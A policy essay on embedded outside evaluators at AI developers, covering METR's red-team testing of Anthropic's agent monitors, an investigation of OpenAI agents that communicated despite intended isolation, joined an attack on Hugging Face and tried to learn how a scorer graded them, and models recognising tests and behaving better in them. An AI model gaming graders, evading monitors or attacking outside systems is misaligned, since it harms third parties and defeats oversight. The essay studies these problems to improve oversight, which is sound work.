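In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents to test whether it would catch misbehaviour. The employee found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic. Some were gaps in the monitors' coverage, and others affected how reliably the monitors assessed the activity they covered. Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

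This is good evidence that an outsider can find real problems quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's monitoring as a whole is adequate. METR does not report testing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person looks at it in time to prevent harm. It also describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix something, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

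### OpenAI: three investigators, six days

The other assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, worked at OpenAI's offices in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an automated scorer would grade their work.

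OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had asked them to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised the company's systems, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises these limits, noting that the episode had lasted about two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole episode in less depth.

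The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out the most direct way of testing an explanation, which is to change one feature of the situation and see whether the model still misbehaves. In July METR had called for investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. The OpenAI investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

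OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice, and each time they learned enough to revise their report substantially. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, so they knew little about agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check how complete their collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board for the week of the attack.

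The investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves. If each were 750,000 words long, and many were longer, three people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need almost eleven years. So the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, spending about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to accept the perspective of whichever agent they were reading about.

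GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expects future investigators to have more reason to worry about sabotage by their own tools. Using a different company's model for part of the analysis would help, but sending it a rival's unreleased transcripts would create a secrecy problem.

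Despite these limits, the public learned more from the six days than it would have from OpenAI's report alone. Outsiders know about the limits because Wijk and colleagues explained them openly.

### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues looked at the two assessments, along with inspections in industries such as banking and nuclear power, to work out what a developer and an evaluator should agree on before they start.

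| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can reach, the alignment of models, or other subjects | At least the three named subjects |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff or documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
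| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
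| Who must respond to serious findings? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, with government as a later backstop |

The study recommends a continuous presence because findings go out of date quickly. A developer may change its monitors, give its agents new tools or start using a stronger model a week after the evaluator leaves. If the developer decides when reviews happen, it may also invite evaluators mainly when it expects a good result. A permanent team avoids both problems but may become too friendly with the people it evaluates, so the study suggests having colleagues who don't work at the company review the team's findings.

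Unannounced visits, which are normal in nuclear safeguards and food inspection, let inspectors see how a company usually operates. They are hard to arrange for outsiders who first need vetting, laptops and passwords. A permanent team already has these, so it could make spot checks with little notice.

The study proposes that developers grant any relevant request for access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they would have to tell the evaluator. Usually the evaluator has to justify the request. The study also discusses a clause that would let a developer withdraw before an unfavourable report came out. This might attract reluctant companies, but the public would then see mostly good results. The final recommendations rightly leave the clause out and give the evaluator editorial control. The study also recommends that the developer publish which of the evaluator's recommendations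 it will adopt and by when.

The study does not settle how serious a finding must be before it goes to the board. Without a threshold, an evaluator and a safety executive could argue for weeks about whether a problem qualifies while the company keeps using the system. They could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on examples in advance, such as any agent that reaches the open internet without permission.

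### What companies have promised and granted

Amodei's September commitment to host embedded evaluators, which Altman promised to match, went further than anything the industry had offered before. Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. Six companies signed looser voluntary commitments at the White House that month, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company could do while giving the evaluator much less access than an employee has.

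More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter intended to make the promises specific. The signatories ask for evaluators who keep full editorial control and whom the developers neither own nor govern. They also ask each company to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, and they ask evaluators to disclose what access they received.

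Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

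Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Readers who see an evaluator's name in a company announcement therefore learn little unless they also know the tier. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

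OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will run two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results).
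- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

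OpenAI grants these assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Judging by the wording alone, he is right. Anthropic also limits access, but it starts with what an employee can see and removes a few categories, whereas OpenAI starts with a question and adds what seems necessary to answer it. The difference will matter when an evaluator comes across something nobody had planned to examine. However, OpenAI's programme has more organisations studying alignment, so one may catch what another misses.

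Apollo's contract also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it weakens the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact. But if an employee gives a truthful warning that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

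### How precise the findings are

Evaluators often report numbers that can look more exact than they are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Stanford's Anka Reuel also told NPR that the problem gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds new sources of variation.

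A strong benchmark score may not predict what happens when people use the system. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools made programmers slower, contrary to expectations. Agents have improved greatly since, so the result is a poor guide to current tools, but it shows why evaluators should measure the effect on people's work instead of inferring it from a benchmark.

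Small choices in a test's design can change its result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers. A test can also measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need help.

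Rewards for good scores make this worse. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how people start to optimise for a metric instead of the goal it was supposed to track, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In China, a developer whose model must refuse 95 percent of a list of bad requests has reason to train it on requests that look like those on the list.

Evaluating AI poses a difficulty that inspecting boilers and banks does not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 1 percent of tests and could report a fifth of the true rate, however many tests they run. Nobody knows the real proportions, but recognition is common enough to matter. Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025,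 which found that the model mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning 2 percent of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20 percent of the time later.

Evaluation teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with the flow of documents and to leave some unread. A small team can be enough in some industries, and American nuclear plants may have as few as two resident inspectors each. But those inspectors work from detailed rules, at plants that change slowly, with a regulator behind them. METR's team has none of these advantages and is better suited to investigating a few questions deeply than to vouching for Anthropic.

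The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a distinction that the companies' pledges can blur. A desk and a laptop give an evaluator the chance to gather evidence, but she also needs a claim that could be false and a test that would reveal it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases assessments on verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test one claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would refute. If Apollo finds none, the strength of that evidence will depend on the share of internal activity it could search and the chance that its methods would have recognised an attempt.

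Evaluators are most reliable when they report a specific flaw that others can reproduce. The bugs that METR found at Anthropic were real regardless of how small the team was. Reports that a team found nothing, and estimates of how often a model misbehaves, deserve more caution.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers object that embedded evaluators will learn secrets, including some outside the scope of the review. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or notice how engineers solve a problem that rivals have not yet solved. The concern is greater because METR takes part in both companies' programmes, so one organisation now has people inside two direct competitors.

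Other industries handle this with fairly ordinary precautions, many of which Charnock and colleagues propose adopting. Evaluators would use company laptops, open only the systems relevant to their work, take no copies away and sit apart from unrelated teams. The company would log what they look at. After finishing, evaluators would have to wait before joining a competitor, as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. An organisation that works at two developers could also assign a separate team to each and forbid the teams to share notes. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to leave for a rival immediately.

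Some of the information developers keep secret bears directly on safety, and no precaution removes the conflict between keeping it secret and evaluating safety fully. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, but a new architecture could change how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. The GovAI study recommends that evaluators measure this faithfulness. METR may be able to measure the effect without seeing the architecture. If it can't, it should state in its report what information was missing and which conclusions this weakens.

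Incidents at METR support the security objection. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole one of its passwords for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed its systems. METR had accidentally left some sensitive test data exposed but found no sign that the attackers accessed it. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and improved its monitoring.

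These episodes are a good reason not to send a developer's most sensitive material to an evaluator's own computers. They are also a reason to prefer embedded assessment to remote testing with the same depth of access, because embedded evaluators can examine the material on the developer's premises and leave it there.

Companies also worry about what a review might uncover. If an evaluator documents a failure, a court might order the document's disclosure, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such an order where the law allows and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will mostly have to accept the remaining risk, because a review that could never embarrass a company would not assure anyone.

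Cost is the weakest objection for a large developer. A review takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, and $400,000 of computing in six days is a lot for a nonprofit. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays" to its research, so a review that prevented one such incident could save enough to pay for many more reviews. Qualified evaluators are the scarcer resource. Anyone METR places inside a developer is unavailable for other work, such as testing models before release, and standard contracts would save only some of that time.

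### What a credible report must state

A report should first state who chose the questions. Readers need to know which systems and dates the evaluators examined, how many people worked for how long, and which subjects the developer ruled out. A reader who missed the section on scope in the OpenAI investigation might assume the safeguards were adequate because the report doesn't discuss them.

The report should then describe what access the evaluators asked for, what they received, and the developer's reason for each refusal. It should label statements that rest on the developer's word. Wijk and colleagues did this when they wrote that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and added that they had noticed no evidence to the contrary. If AI agents did part of the analysis, the report should name the model and explain how people checked its work.

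Readers should be able to see the evidence for each conclusion and how confident the evaluators are in it. "We found no attempts at sabotage" means little unless the evaluators also report how many transcripts they searched, how they chose them, and how often the search caught attempts they had planted as a check.

The report should state who controlled the final text and whether any redaction affects a conclusion. In the investigation at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms, and the investigators stated at the top of their report whether the redactions mattered. The Frontier Risk Report was less clear about redactions because METR removed some supporting context without marking each removal. A report should also list earlier recommendations that the developer has not carried out.

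Finally, an evaluation should state when its conclusions stop applying. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a finding that a developer's monitors cover all its internal agents might lapse as soon as the developer changes the monitors.

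## Choosing and paying those who test

An evaluator can include everything a credible report needs and still go easy on a developer it hopes will hire it again. Anyone designing oversight must therefore decide who tests, who picks the tester and who pays.

### Government testers or private ones

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software approval and company accounts. It rated each industry's audits as more critical if failures could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks were uncertain, if checking a company's claims was expensive, or if the auditor had to see sensitive information.

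Governments did more of the auditing themselves where the audits were more critical and where a few companies dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues describe how public bodies judge the evidence on cybersecurity at nuclear plants and collect it jointly with the plants' own staff. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

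For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight would examine a developer's security and internal decision-making, and run the tests that need only ordinary access. The researchers roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, while the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office has 36.

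The comparison describes how governments divide the work, but it doesn't measure whether the division prevents accidents. A government might inspect nuclear plants itself because voters fear them, whether or not private inspectors would do it better. The ratings also rest on rough proxies, such as counting news search results to measure public concern.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can build enough expertise, and would give most of the work to private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. Some of the group work for such organisations. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Brundage's institute, AVERI, has funding from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

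Both proposals leave security and governance audits to private firms under public supervision. They differ mainly on who should test models for dangerous abilities. The case for government testing is strongest where a test requires state secrets. To check whether a model can design a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which answers are correct, and no government will give that information to a private company lightly. Testing whether a model deceives its developer requires no such secrets, and private groups such as Apollo Research and METR have a lot of experience with it.

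Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as the most independent kind of auditor, though they call the rating idealised. CAISI, a public body, showed the limits of that independence in 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. They had no such power over METR, a private group. A country with only a public tester can lose its published evidence whenever the government finds it inconvenient, so a private group that can test the same models is worth having.

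Public and private testers can also split the work of a single test. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For example, a private evaluator could ask a model thousands of biology questions, and government specialists could judge the few answers that looked dangerous.

### Why a paid evaluator may go easy

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from each of five developers and finds a serious flaw at one of them. If it reports the flaw bluntly and loses that client, its income falls by a fifth, and the other four may also look for a more lenient evaluator. A mild report does the evaluator no harm unless somebody later discovers the flaw and asks why the evaluator played it down.

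This can affect the findings even if nobody offers a bribe. Psychological research suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they want to. A study of one credit-rating agency found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also describe conflicts of interest that don't involve fees. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares that she can't sell yet, and one who hopes to work there later has a reason not to offend it.

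### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different rules would help comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

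Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, each team needed recertification every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

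The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 in the first year |
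| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured again at a random 20 percent, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 or $800 for the less accurate half of auditors and $1,050 for the rest |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants just under the limit, where a false reading attracts the least attention, while the colleges' measurements put only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

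The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were more honest at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. The improvement was therefore not simply the result of better auditors moving to the plants under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since it shrinks by a third to a half if the researchers trim the most extreme readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

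Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the law barely rose. This suggests that owners cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator ordered a closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 50 percent over the limit.

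Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They could not tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings.

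### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were available in the first year. By contrast, perhaps three or four organisations could run a thorough embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer, and there are only a few such developers. If a public office assigned evaluators to developers at random, each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer. But the developer could no longer replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. This protection matters more when losing one client could put an evaluator out of business.

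An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, so assignments would also need to last longer than in Gujarat, where an auditor could learn what it needed in a day's visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year for settings like this. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight by a regulator.

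The re-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two teams can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare numbers, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a developer monitors its AI agents well enough. Some of an evaluator's work can still be compared directly. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same saved version of the model, or reread a sample of the transcripts the first evaluator classified as harmless.

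Another way to check evaluators would be to plant flaws for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could have someone at the developer disable a few safeguards in a test copy of the developer's monitoring system, then count how many the evaluator found. The evaluator's bonus could depend on the result. But if the planted flaws were always of the same kind, evaluators would learn to look for that kind and neglect others.

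A flat fee also works less well for AI evaluations than for the audits in Gujarat, where auditors had a fixed list of measurements to take. An investigation of a frontier developer has no natural end, so an evaluator on a flat fee earns more per hour by stopping early. Paying for time and computing costs would remove that incentive.

In AI, as in Gujarat, a suspiciously low price suggests that the auditor will do little checking. The six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing. If a firm offers to audit a frontier developer's safety for $50,000, it probably plans to read what the developer gives it and do little else.

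The fall in pollution is the study's result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so plant owners knew that it acted on bad reports. American AI developers face no such regulator. Honest audits would still inform customers and the public, but they might not change a developer's behaviour as much.

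About 30 percent of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, although the law required one. The researchers suspect that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. A developer with something to hide can avoid testing even more easily where it is voluntary.

### Who pays evaluators now

METR depends less on money from the companies it evaluates than most auditors in other industries do. According to CNBC, it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it accepts none from AI companies, frontier developers' employees or anyone acting on those employees' behalf. An earlier policy, which its founder describes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, allowed gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

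METR still gets a lot of free use of the companies' models, which a developer unhappy with a report could end. METR would cope with losing this better now than a few years ago, since it announced about $71 million in donation commitments over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions during all of 2024.

Donations can create their own bias, because someone who gives money out of fear of losing control of AI may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI.

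Some White House officials and AI executives also consider evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Rules about money don't cover marriages or friendships, and a ban on personal ties would exclude many of the best evaluators in such a small field. Disclosure is more realistic, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove. Readers can then look for a second opinion on any findings the conflict might have affected.

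CNBC reports that Anthropic pays directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic does so because it considers the work urgent, but it says pooled or government money would be better in the long run. Losing one evaluation contract would hardly affect a firm as large as Accenture, but a consulting firm may hope to sell the same client other services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

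The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions on ownership and editorial control would keep a developer from editing a report or giving the evaluator orders, but an evaluator that depends on fees could still worry about its next contract while writing the report.

### Regulatory markets, step by step

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would turn private evaluation into something closer to regulation. Suppose a government wants banks' AI systems to stop approving fraudulent payments. Hadfield and Clark would have it proceed like this:

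1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. The law requires every bank to hire a licensed regulator, but each bank chooses its own.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, checks whether the bank meets them and penalises violations. It might use software that automatically samples the bank's payments.
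5. The government audits the private regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail to deliver the outcome.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments will build better testing technology, and hope that competition will lead private regulators to invest in it. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so small states could use its services without developing all the expertise themselves.

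Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are a narrower version of this idea. They check whether a developer has met the government's goals, and most state proposals make using one voluntary. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, stress that the IVO designs and runs the tests itself. Developers would have reasons to volunteer, since insurers might charge verified companies less and governments could buy only from them. An Ohio bill would also have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

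Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted IVOs in several states. Fathom also helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire IVOs. It helps fund Brundage's institute too, so the leading proposals for private auditing come from overlapping groups.

### What California and Connecticut have enacted

An early version of California's first IVO bill would have given a company immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from an AI model if a private body had certified that model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Developers will pay more for an easy certificate when it brings more legal protection, so a lenient certifier could have sold companies immunity from claims by the people they hurt.

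The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much milder. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A court may treat the audit as a sign that the developer took care, but the developer can still lose. Developers therefore have less to gain from a certificate that is easy to get, but also less reason to seek an honest one.

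SB 813 lets organisations apply for IVO status if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Approved organisations must report every year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence. A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Nor may they assign anyone who had major responsibility for the audit's subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

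The rule on financial interests, if read literally, could exclude any auditor who depends on the developer's fee. California would probably apply it only to things like shareholdings, since the literal reading would make almost every audit market illegal. The state could settle the matter by capping the share of an auditor's income that may come from one company.

Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registration rule applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The rule may therefore not cover an evaluator who studies whether a model can hack a hospital, unless the study also checks compliance with a state law such as SB 53. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared companies would face different auditing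 rules in different places. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to move faster. They must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and open the register that year, although Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline for the register. He also asked experts whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments.

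Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 that allows its consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The IVOs' certificates will help companies in court but won't shield them completely. The pilot could produce useful evidence if the department compares the IVOs' findings with incidents that come to light later. But with at most five IVOs and perhaps a few dozen certificates, it may take years to tell whether an IVO's good record is due to care or luck.

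### Can the threat of losing a licence keep an IVO honest?

AI Frontiers objects that under these plans developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO could attract clients by being lenient, much as auditors did in Gujarat. Competition could then make tests easier to pass, instead of improving them as Hadfield and Clark expect.

Hadfield and Freedman answer that the government can revoke a licence if an IVO's independence is compromised, its plan turns out to be misleading or its methods become obsolete. This would improve on the present system, in which evaluators need neither approval nor a licence. But auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates too, and because almost nobody checked their work, the threat had little effect and they still reported false compliance in 29 percent of readings.

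A hypothetical example shows how much checking might be necessary. Suppose an IVO can keep a $3 million contract only by overlooking a flaw, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. The government rechecks one certificate in ten and detects leniency in half of the lenient ones it rechecks. The IVO then has a 5 percent chance of losing its licence, an expected loss of $1 million, which is less than the contract is worth. The government would have to recheck more than 30 percent of certificates to make leniency unprofitable.

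Rechecking an IVO's work requires some of the technical skill that governments hoped to get from IVOs. It requires less than testing every model would, so a small office like CAISI could plausibly do it. The office would need access to the same models and records as the IVO, and the laws that create the licences should guarantee that access.

Governments may also hesitate to revoke a licence if few organisations hold one. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and closed one, the other four might be too busy to take over its clients. The state could threaten a milder penalty, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, which officials would be more willing to use.

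### An overseer, a common fund and assigned auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits AI auditors. They would base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and fines those responsible. A similar body for AI could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

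Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the accounting board did not remove the basic conflict of interest. Three former heads of the US securities regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. An overseer can catch some auditors who go easy on their clients. Brundage and colleagues also want to reduce the temptation to do so, by making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that AI developers can't shop for easy terms, and requiring a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

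Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers fund evaluations but not choose the evaluators. Each company would pay perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate those who had worked with a single company for too long. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, start the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it.

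If a fund were voluntary, a large contributor embarrassed by its evaluators could stop paying, and the fund's managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator. The central fund in Gujarat did not have this weakness. A legal duty to contribute would solve the problem, because a developer would pay the same amount whether or not it liked the findings. Stein and colleagues similarly favour a mix of industry fees and public money.

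One proposal is to keep a pool of qualified auditors and appoint each to the work that matches its expertise. A public office could adapt this to the few evaluators that exist today by listing the groups able to examine, say, a developer's monitoring of its agents, removing any with a serious conflict of interest, and drawing one at random for a three-year term. The developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a contract with a rival, but could not choose the replacement. If only one group understands a subject, a random draw would be pointless, and the office would do better to pay to train a second group.

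### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to find out how dangerous each developer is. If an insurer covers up to $2 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance each year of paying in full, it must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If an evaluator friendly to the developer persuaded the insurer that the chance was only 0.5 percent, it would charge $10 million and lose an average of $10 million a year. The insurer would therefore want accurate evaluators, and it could choose and pay them itself.

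Insurers could also pay for precautions that benefit other people. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which makes the neighbouring houses safer too. Its owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' benefit, but a company that insures most of the street has good reason to. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly fund research on safeguards that all of them could use.

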